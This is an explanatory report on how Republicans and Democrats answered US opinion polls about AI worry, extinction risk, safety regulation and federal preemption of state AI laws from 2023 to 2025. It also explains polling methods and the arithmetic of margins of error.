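# Republicans, Democrats and AI risk in US opinion polls, 2023 to 2025

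## How party differences are measured, and where party leaders stood

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of US opinion polls in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pollsters have since asked Americans whether AI worries them, whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether the government should regulate it, and whom they trust to do so. A person can worry about AI without expecting a catastrophe, or want rules without trusting the federal government to write them. Most pollsters also publish results separately for Republicans and Democrats, because party predicts Americans' opinions on many other subjects, such as immigration and gun control.

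Between 2023 and 2025, the national leaders of the two parties moved apart on AI regulation. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, ordered federal agencies to develop safety tests for AI systems. President Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked that order on his first day back in office, and by the end of 2025 his administration was trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Voters did not divide in the same way. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, describes their April 2025 survey from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI.

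Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on the question. Another writer could use the same two numbers to report that support for regulation is 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### Who asks the questions, and who answers

Four organizations supply much of the evidence. Pew Research Center is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions. It recruits a standing group of respondents, the American Trends Panel, by writing to a random sample of home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) used that panel to survey 5,023 adults in June 2025. Gallup recruits its own panel through randomly chosen phone numbers and addresses. Both are probability panels, meaning that the pollster picks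 whom to approach and nearly every adult has some chance of selection.

YouGov, by contrast, uses an opt-in panel. According to its *Methodology*, any adult living in the United States can join, and members earn points that they can exchange for small sums of money. YouGov chooses which members to invite to each survey so that as a group they resemble the population in age, race, education and past voting. It then weights the results, giving more influence to the answers of people whose groups are underrepresented.

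The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an advocacy group that commissions polls, the first from YouGov in July 2023. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI said it would "gauge and shape public opinion" and press lawmakers to act against catastrophic risks. The same announcement gives two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. AIPI now describes itself as an independent research organization, though its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying non-profit. These facts don't make its numbers wrong, but they are a reason to read the exact wording of its questions and to give more weight to results when a pollster with no stake in the issue has found something similar.

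The pollsters also study different populations. Pew and Gallup usually describe all adults. YouGov's target varies by survey, and its August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, covered adult citizens. AIPI polls voters. Fox News, in a December 2025 poll that touched on AI, interviewed registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. These groups overlap heavily but differ, since roughly a third of eligible Americans sit out presidential elections. A poll of "likely voters" also depends on the pollster's guess about who will turn out. A difference of a few points between a Pew figure and an AIPI figure may therefore reflect only who was sampled.

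Pollsters also group people by party in different ways. Many Americans call themselves independents but, when pressed, say they lean towards one party. Pew counts these leaners with that party, so its "Republicans" include Republican-leaning independents. Other pollsters show independents as a third group, which made up about 30% of the sample in AIPI's June 2026 poll. Leaners tend to hold their party's views a little less firmly than people who identify with the party, so counting them usually narrows the difference between the parties somewhat.

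### Gaps, majorities and polarization

The partisan gap is the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who give it, in percentage points. A cross-party majority exists when more than half of each party gives the same answer. The two measures are independent. For example, if 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans favor a law, the gap is a large 24 points, but the law still has a cross-party majority. If 46% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans favor another law, the gap is only 2 points, but neither party has a majority in favor.

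Polarization is the widening over time of the gap between the parties' answers to the same question. A single poll can show the gap but not whether it has widened. If support for the first law had stood at 60% and 55% two years earlier, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 24, and the parties would have polarized even though a majority of each still supported the law. Any claim that the 2024 election polarized the parties needs polls that asked comparable people the same question before and after it.

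### How large a gap has to be

Every poll interviews a sample, and a different sample would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error measures this variation. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a margin of 3 points means that if the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. The published margin applies to the whole sample. The margin for each party is larger because it is based on fewer people, and the margin for the gap between two parties is larger still.

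Pew's June 2025 survey had a margin of 1.6 points on its 5,023 adults. Kennedy and colleagues list no sample sizes by party, but if leaners are included, about 2,350 people in each party is a reasonable assumption. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of people, so each party's margin is

1.6 × √(5,023 ÷ 2,350) ≈ 2.3 points.

The survey's 2,355 men offer a check, since Pew gives their margin as 2.4. The margin on the gap then comes from squaring the two parties' margins, adding them and taking the square root:

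√(2.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.3 points.

The margin of error on the gap between Republicans and Democrats is about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) the margin on each party's figure. Republicans and Democrats are separate groups of respondents, so their chance errors are unrelated and partly cancel. The multiplier is larger in election polls, where the margin on a candidate's lead is about twice the margin on the candidate's own share. In those polls the same people choose between two candidates, so a chance error that pushes one candidate up pushes the other down.

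Smaller polls measure party differences much less precisely. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, with an overall margin of 4.2 points. By the same arithmetic, the margin is about 7 points for each party and about 10 for the gap between them, so a 7-point gap in a poll of this size is compatible with no real difference.

Margins of error also matter when judging whether a majority is real. In the earlier invented example, the figures were 77% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans. With margins like those in Pew's survey, the Republican figure would lie between roughly 51% and 55%, so there would be a majority in both parties. With margins like those in AIPI's, it could be anywhere from 46% to 60%, so the 24-point gap would still be clear evidence of a party difference, but the Republican majority would be uncertain.

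Detecting polarization is harder still, because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own error. The gap has to change by nearly 5 points between two surveys the size of Pew's, or by about 14 between two the size of AIPI's, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A series of polls in which the gap keeps moving in the same direction can be good evidence even if the change between any two of them could be due to chance.

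All of this covers only sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) cites studies that put a poll's average total error at closer to twice what the printed margin implies, because some people never respond and others misread the question. The margin itself is harder to justify for opt-in panels, because nobody knows the odds that a given person will join one and, as Gallup points out, the usual formula assumes those odds are known.

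Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers from three probability panels and three opt-in samples with 28 facts known from government data. Almost 30,000 people in all answered the same questions in 2021. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from the roughly 8% of adults in those samples who said "yes" to nearly everything.

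Suppose 8% of the people in an AI poll carelessly agree with every statement, and they are spread evenly across the parties. A true figure of 48% would then appear as 52%, a false majority, while a true gap of 24 points would shrink to 22. Opt-in polls would therefore exaggerate agreement between the parties and slightly understate their differences. The effect may be smaller in practice. Pew did not name the companies it tested, and YouGov screens out people who rush or contradict themselves, though Gallup notes that it made no attempt to remove poor-quality answers.

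Probability panels also have problems. All three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they contain too many politically engaged people, who are probably also the most aware of what their party's leaders think. The cumulative response rate for Pew's June 2025 survey was 3%, after refusals and dropouts at every stage of recruitment.

### Where the leaders stood, 2023 to 2025

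In political science, a party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters may use to form their own view. Cues should matter most on a new and technical subject, where few people already have an opinion. How much they could have affected public opinion on AI depends on how clear they were and when they came.

Biden gave the first strong signal of a party leader's position on AI risk on October 30, 2023, when he issued *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023). Its eight principles begin with the requirement that AI be "safe and secure", and it called for ways to test systems and reduce their risks before they were used. The risks it named included AI that helps people make biological weapons and AI that evades human control through deception. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The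 Republican Party's July 2024 election platform promised to repeal the order.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), most of them on unrelated matters such as climate and immigration, so a voter could easily have missed it. Vice President JD Vance was more pointed three weeks later at an international AI summit in Paris. He told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

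The debate then turned to the states, which had begun to pass AI laws while Congress passed few. Republican leaders in Congress sought federal preemption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Under the Senate version, a state that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as Eichen and colleagues recount, along with state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

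Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain, so the 99 votes do not mean that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. The White House did not change its position either. Later in July it published its AI Action Plan, which moved federal policy "in favor of fewer regulations", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. The plan also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money.

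In November Republican leaders tried again, this time through the annual defense bill. The effort, which the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) linked to House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order. According to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), it told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national framework. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much the states need the money.

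Several prominent Republicans disagreed. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called AI a force "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Toscano and Stone (2026) later tested the passage containing this phrase on voters in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that itself campaigns against preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the amendment that removed the ban in July, and later drafted a large federal AI bill. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the federal campaign and proposed new AI protections for his state in December 2025.

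Democrats were also divided. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill passed by Democratic legislators that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and made them legally liable for serious harm. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had also opposed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

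From 2023 to 2025, the clearest division was between the Biden and Trump administrations. Members of Congress and state politicians divided less clearly by party, and Republican voters who looked to their party for guidance in 2025 could find Vance and Hawley taking opposite positions. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier still thought that few leaders of either party had taken a strong stand.

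## Worry about AI and the belief that it could threaten humanity

In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. By mid-2025 the two parties were about equally worried, and Democrats had become slightly more likely to think that AI threatens humanity. The evidence for this change is stronger than the evidence that the 2024 election caused it.

### Four different questions

Pollsters have measured at least four attitudes that headlines tend to call "fear" of AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI threatens humanity's future. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports a daily survey on whether Americans want AI developed further.

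General concern about AI and fear of extinction from it can vary with age in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those under 30. Four months earlier, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Older Americans seem to dislike the spread of AI without expecting it to cause human extinction.

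People can also fear AI and still support its development. One of Jones's respondents, a 25-year-old woman, worried that society would use AI to "further enslave the majority of the population", but chose "somewhat agree" when asked whether she supported developing it further.

The share of people who say they are concerned about extinction can't be read as the share who expect it, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it seems. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may reasonably answer "very concerned" because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction is quite likely but centuries away may answer "not very concerned".

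In April 2023 YouGov asked respondents how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of human extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God they were 62% and 42%. Presumably some religious respondents expect God to end the world and don't see that as a reason to worry.

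### Worry about AI in daily life

Pew first asked its question in 2021, when 37% of adults were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and rose to 52% by August 2023. Concern also rose even among adults who had heard a lot about AI, from 31% to 47% in those eight months.

The national figure has barely changed since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Opinion within particular groups may still have shifted while the total stayed stable.

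The parties moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI (Mahoning Matters, *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*, 2025). By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). If the parties are about the same size, the 9-point fall among Republicans and the 5-point rise among Democrats nearly cancelled out, and their average fell from 52.5% to 50.5%.

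The partisan gap went from −13 points to +1, a change about three times as large as chance could plausibly produce between two surveys of this size. This ended a difference that had existed since the start of the series. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were mainly concerned, about 15 points below the Republican share, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties' other answers also matched in 2025, with 39% of each equally concerned and excited and about one in ten mainly excited.

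Pew's results don't show that Republicans stopped worrying, because its question asks people to weigh concern against excitement. A Republican who became more excited, and no less concerned, could move from "more concerned" to "equally both". Fox News asks voters only how concerned they are. In its December 2025 poll, 63% were extremely or very concerned, up 7 points in two years. Concern rose 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen by less than 7 among Republicans, perhaps by about 3. Democrats may have become more worried while some Republicans became more hopeful, which would fit both sets of polls.

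Changes in who belongs to each party may also account for part of the shift. Men are less worried about AI than women, with 46% of men and 55% of women mainly concerned in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2025). If more men joined the Republicans than left them between 2023 and 2025, the party's average worry would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. Age matters too, as concern rose from 42% to 47% over the same period among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, and fell from 59% to 52% among those aged 50 to 64.

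### Did the change start before the election?

Pew's August 2024 survey is the most useful one for dating the change. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 adults surveyed less than three months before the presidential election. If the gap between the parties had already narrowed by then, Trump's victory can't have caused that part of the narrowing.

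Pew's tables for the survey break down the answers on concern by gender, age and race, but not by party. Anderson and Bishop describe Republicans as the more concerned party from 2021 onwards, which suggests that they still were in August 2024. But their written comparison runs from 2023 to 2025 and doesn't give the size of the Republican lead in between, which could have been 12 points or 2. That comparison can't separate the effect of the election from the effects of anything else in the 15 months before it, including the campaign and the rapid spread of AI tools.

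McClain and Park also don't say whether the parties were still level in June 2026, since they report concern only by age. A poll that YouGov ran with *The Economist* in May and June 2026 partly answers the question. In it, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 28% negatively, while more Democrats expected harm than benefit.

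### Whether AI threatens humanity

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 61% agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023), 70% of 2020 Trump voters agreed, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Among evangelical Christians, 32% agreed strongly, compared with 24% of others. Gizmodo reported from the same poll that more than two-thirds of Americans were worried about AI's effect on humanity's future, so a few people were worried without calling AI a threat.

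By April 2025 the order of the parties had reversed. In a poll that month, Eichen and colleagues found that 56% of Americans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The share was 60% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, whereas in 2023 the Republican side had led by 10 points.

That comparison is weaker than Pew's. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, and Reuters and Ipsos grouped people by their 2020 vote, which leaves out nonvoters. A 7-point gap could also be due to chance if the University of Massachusetts poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common sample size. The reversal is believable mainly because it matches the direction of Pew's much firmer result. In both polls, more than half of each side saw a threat, although the Republican figure of 53% is too close to half for us to be certain that a majority of Republicans did.

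"Threat to humanity" is also vague. It could mean extinction, mass unemployment, or a society in which nobody can tell what is true. Far fewer people agree when the wording rules out the milder meanings. In the same 2026 poll with *The Economist*, YouGov asked whether people agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The claim comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the question did not name.

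### Concern about extinction

YouGov began polling on human extinction from AI in April 2023. Of the 20,810 adults surveyed, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that earlier questions had primed people to worry. One included the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", and another was about whether AI would overtake human intelligence.

YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens that month. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about profound risks to later in the survey. Respondents first considered human extinction in general, and could then say that AI couldn't possibly cause it, as 10% did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so priming evidently hadn't produced the first result. However, AI ranked only fifth among the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and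 climate change.

Concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, according to YouGov. The June poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was similar, chance alone could produce a change of nearly 6 points, so the 6-point rise is only just large enough to take seriously. It is more credible because the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society also rose in YouGov's polling, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June. Even so, concern about extinction was no higher in June 2025 than in April 2023.

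YouGov's articles on these polls don't break down concern about extinction by party. The closest comparison is a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which YouGov asked about the possibility that *a technology* would end the human race. Some 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The 9-point difference is probably real, since its margin of error, calculated as for Pew earlier, is between 7 and 8 points.

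The broader question covered extinction by any technology, so respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or an engineered virus rather than AI. It drew less concern, 41% overall, than the 2025 question about AI alone, although anyone who fears extinction by AI should logically also fear extinction by technology. YouGov noticed the same pattern in 2023, when 43% were concerned about extinction from any cause but 66% about extinction from nuclear weapons. Naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine. It may also affect the parties differently, so the 9-point party gap on the broader question can't be treated as a later measurement of the gap on AI.

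### A daily survey of support for AI

Jones's survey can help with the question of timing because it began before the election and has continued every day since. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, started it on April 18, 2024. Each day an automated system invites 11 people, chosen at random from about 90,000 eligible American users of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones converts to scores from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026 he had answers from 8,551 people.

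Average support was positive throughout but fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily samples to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 18, 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then began to decline. That fits the growing pessimism YouGov recorded between March and June.

Average support among Republicans overtook that among Democrats in December 2024, several months before this turning point, and remained higher. With about 330 respondents a month (eleven a day), each party's monthly average may come from little more than a hundred people, so the exact month this happened is uncertain. The evidence that the parties' trends diverged is stronger. When Jones modeled the whole series, the difference between the trends was too large to be plausibly explained by sampling chance (p < 0.001).

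Jones offers three possible explanations. Republicans may have found AI more appealing as it became more commercial. Democrats may have been put off by AI's association with Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI and a major supporter of Trump's campaign. Or people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party is in power, or is about to be.

The third explanation fits the broad pattern. Republicans were the more worried party in Pew's surveys while Biden was president, but not after Trump returned to office. The explanation fits the first crossing, in December 2024, less well. Trump had won but Biden was still in office, so voters would have to have reacted to power they expected their party to hold. Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order and Vance's speech in Paris came later, so they can't have caused that crossing, though they may have kept the parties apart afterward.

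Jones surveyed people who do paid tasks online through Prolific. Fewer than 5% of his respondents were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults, so his averages probably differ from the country's. But a sample that is unrepresentative in the same way every month would not by itself make the parties change places. The sample could explain the change only if the kinds of Republicans or Democrats on Prolific changed around the time of the election. This is possible, especially if some people began calling themselves Republicans once the party had won.

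The lack of a control is more serious, because there was only one election, and Musk's new political role and the growth of commercial AI came at about the same time. It would have helped to ask the same people about a technology with no link to Musk, such as gene editing. If Republicans had also become more favorable to that technology in December 2024, it would support the explanation based on power, whereas a change only in their views of AI would make something about AI or its owners the likelier cause. Without such a comparison, the next test will come when the presidency changes party again.

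### The gap depends on the harm

Jones also invited people to explain their answers in a few sentences, and nearly 6,000 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold with each year of the survey. This is relevant to party differences because environmental concerns already divide Republicans and Democrats on many other subjects.

YouGov's early 2026 survey asked about the effects of technology in general, and 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on the environment. Democrats were also more concerned about its effects on economic inequality and discrimination, by 26 points in each case. Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%. An overall question such as Pew's lets people choose which harms to think about, so equal totals in the two parties may reflect quite different worries.

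The gap between the parties on environmental concern was much smaller when the question was about AI itself. In a 2025 poll by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans by 13 points, the smallest difference for any industry in the poll. The other industries are known for high greenhouse gas emissions, which the parties have argued about for decades. Many Republicans may not yet have connected AI with that argument.

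Among EPIC's respondents, 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the environment. The gap between the parties was 6 points for the economy and 7 for people's own lives.

Local effects may be keeping the partisan gap on the environment small. Companies are building many AI data centers in rural areas, where the centers can raise electricity demand and bills. Rural residents, who tend to vote Republican, were less likely than city residents to tell EPIC that AI would help the environment, the economy or themselves. When YouGov asked in 2026 about building data centers in people's own communities, 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed.

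## Support for safety rules among voters and politicians

Since 2023, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats have supported most of the AI safety rules pollsters have asked about. They agree less on whether the government has done enough and whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Politicians divide by party more clearly than voters do.

### Rules in general

After its first poll in July 2023, the AI Policy Institute announced "overwhelming bipartisan support" for limits on AI. Of the 1,001 voters YouGov interviewed, 64% supported a policy that would license developers of advanced AI, test their models for safety and have independent experts audit them. Only 13% opposed it. 58% of all voters agreed more broadly that the federal government should "thoroughly regulate AI", but the institute reports only "a plurality" of Republicans agreeing. A plurality is normally the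 largest group but less than half, so a majority of Republicans probably did not agree.

In the same poll, 30% of voters were unsure about creating a federal agency to regulate AI, while 56% supported the idea and 14% opposed it, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

In 2023 Pew, which has no stake in the answer, asked whether people worried more that government regulation of generative AI would go too far or not far enough. Governing (2023) reports that 67% worried it would not go far enough, while 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats worried it would go too far. At most 61% of Republicans and about 75% of Democrats can therefore have worried that it would not go far enough. Those limits average 68%, close to the overall 67%, so very few people can have skipped the question, and the Republican figure must be close to 60%. Majorities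 in both parties thus worried more about too little regulation, with a gap of about 14 points between them, at least two months before Biden signed his executive order.

### Safety against speed

People can easily say they support AI rules when a poll question mentions no drawbacks, so asking them to choose between rules and faster development is a stricter test. Gallup asked such a question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology and so had no obvious reason to want a cautious answer. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% of all adults preferred speed with fewer rules.

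Gallup did not say which rules it meant. The word "maintain" also suggests that the rules already exist, and pairing safety with data security lets someone who cares only about privacy choose the cautious answer. Support for rules does not always mean support for government rules. Gallup found that 97% of adults said AI safety should be subject to rules, but when asked who should write them, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together (people could choose both).

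The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 question about racing China had a more serious wording problem. TIME reports that 75% of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option also included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a Republican who wanted to beat China could easily choose it on national security grounds. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

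Fox News asked a plainer version of the question in December 2025. About 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach that managed AI's risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities "across the board" favored caution, although Democrats were more cautious than Republicans. The preference for caution therefore doesn't depend on an advocacy group's wording, but the exact tie between the parties in the institute's poll may depend on it.

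### Testing the effect of wording

In April 2023 YouGov ran an experiment on wording. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some large AI systems. YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 respondents one of three questions about a pause:

- A plain question, with no arguments, drew 57% support.
- A question that cited the letter and its fears of "profound risks" drew 61%.
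- A question that added the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, drew 60%.

Each version went to about 330 people, so differences of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The experiment rules out a large effect from these wordings but not a small one. In YouGov's larger poll earlier that month, 69% had supported the second version, where it followed a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. That question may have raised support, or the letter may have been fresher in people's minds.

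In surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents read a briefing on each proposal and then judge arguments for and against it that experts on both sides have reviewed. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults that began on July 30, 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan.

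Respondents considered arguments for and against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people in areas such as health care, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including one that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. After weighing both, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported requiring such systems to pass a government test for legal violations, biased decisions and security weaknesses before use.

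This is the best available answer to the complaint that pollsters get agreement by asking vague or one-sided questions, but it has limits. The respondents came from opt-in panels, where some people agree with everything. The briefing compared the approach to the testing of new drugs, a familiar and fairly popular kind of regulation (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Respondents also read two balanced arguments, whereas voters in a political campaign hear mostly from their own side.

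Most of the Maryland proposals also concern discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms rather than catastrophe. The evidence on rules for the most advanced models comes largely from the AI Policy Institute. In its June 2026 poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of such models before wide release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* This 12-point gap is larger than the gap on any domestic proposal in Maryland's 2025 survey.

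### Biden's executive order

If voters follow party cues, Republicans should be less willing to support a rule once they know a Democratic president made it. The AI Policy Institute announced that 69% of voters, including 64% of Republicans, supported Biden's order on AI when it was new. If Republicans, Democrats and independents each made up about a third of the sample, Democratic support would have been about 78%, roughly 14 points higher than Republican support.

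The announcement names Biden but doesn't give the question's wording. If respondents saw his name, nearly two-thirds of Republicans supported an AI policy they knew was his, which would be good evidence that cues were weak. If they saw only a description of the order, the result is little evidence about cues. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* has the same problem. It found that more than 70% of each party supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe. Respondents could support these standards, which were one part of the order, without approving of the order or of Biden.

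A poll from July 2024 suggests that the cue had some effect. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that 30% of Biden voters and 31% of Trump voters chose the strictest form of AI regulation offered, and that hardly anyone in either group wanted to eliminate regulation. Yet Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to favor repealing Biden's order.

### Before and after the 2024 election

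In February 2024, the Maryland researchers had asked 3,610 registered voters about most of their 2025 proposals, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked about many of the proposals again in February 2026 for the program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The table gives support among Republicans, then Democrats, with the partisan gap in brackets.

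| Proposal | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 76 / 88 (+12) | 84 / 81 (−3) | 78 / 82 (+4) |
| Government audits of AI in use | 74 / 82 (+8) | 82 / 78 (−4) | 73 / 77 (+4) |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 67 / 81 (+14) | 77 / 76 (−1) | – |
| New federal AI agency | 68 / 81 (+13) | – | 79 / 85 (+6) |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83 / 85 (+2) | 83 / 81 (−2) | 89 / 88 (−1) |
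| No deepfakes in campaign ads | 83 / 86 (+3) | 83 / 78 (−5) | 85 / 83 (−2) |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77 / 85 (+8) | 75 / 77 (+2) | 81 / 82 (+1) |

The gap between the parties did not widen after the election on any of these proposals. On tests, audits and disclosure it shrank by 12 to 15 points between 2024 and 2025. If each party made up about 40% of both samples, chance alone could produce a change of nearly 8 points. Those three changes are therefore probably real, but most of the others are too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 survey covered only registered voters and used a different panel company.

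The program's researchers wrote in 2025 that overall support for testing had "barely changed". It fell from 81% to 79%, but rose 8 points among Republicans and fell 7 points among Democrats. The proposals on which opinion shifted most between 2024 and 2025 would all let federal officials examine companies' AI systems. By 2025 those officials worked for Trump, and by early 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Voters may support such powers more when their own party would use them. Labels on deepfakes require much less official judgment, and the partisan gap on them barely changed.

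### Preemption

Republican support for state AI laws is weaker than the headlines from 2025 suggest. In May 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, polled voters about the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025) reports that the nonprofit was then leading a coalition of 77 organizations against the ban.

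Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* reports that 78% of Republicans agreed with a statement that called AI exciting but risky and concluded that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". In the same poll, only 50% of Republicans opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, and 31% supported it. The loaded statement apparently made Republicans look far more united than they were.

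The next month the Institute for Family Studies, which also opposes preemption, polled 763 people who had voted in 2024 and found that 55% opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 65% to 14%, and Trump voters by 44% to 23%, with a third of Trump voters unsure (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 2025). In both polls, more Republicans or Trump voters opposed preemption than supported it, but the opponents were not a majority.

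National opinion hardly changed when Republican leaders tried again in November. In an Institute for Family Studies poll, 57% opposed and 19% favored a provision in a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI. Some respondents in each poll may have objected more to using an unrelated bill than to preemption itself.

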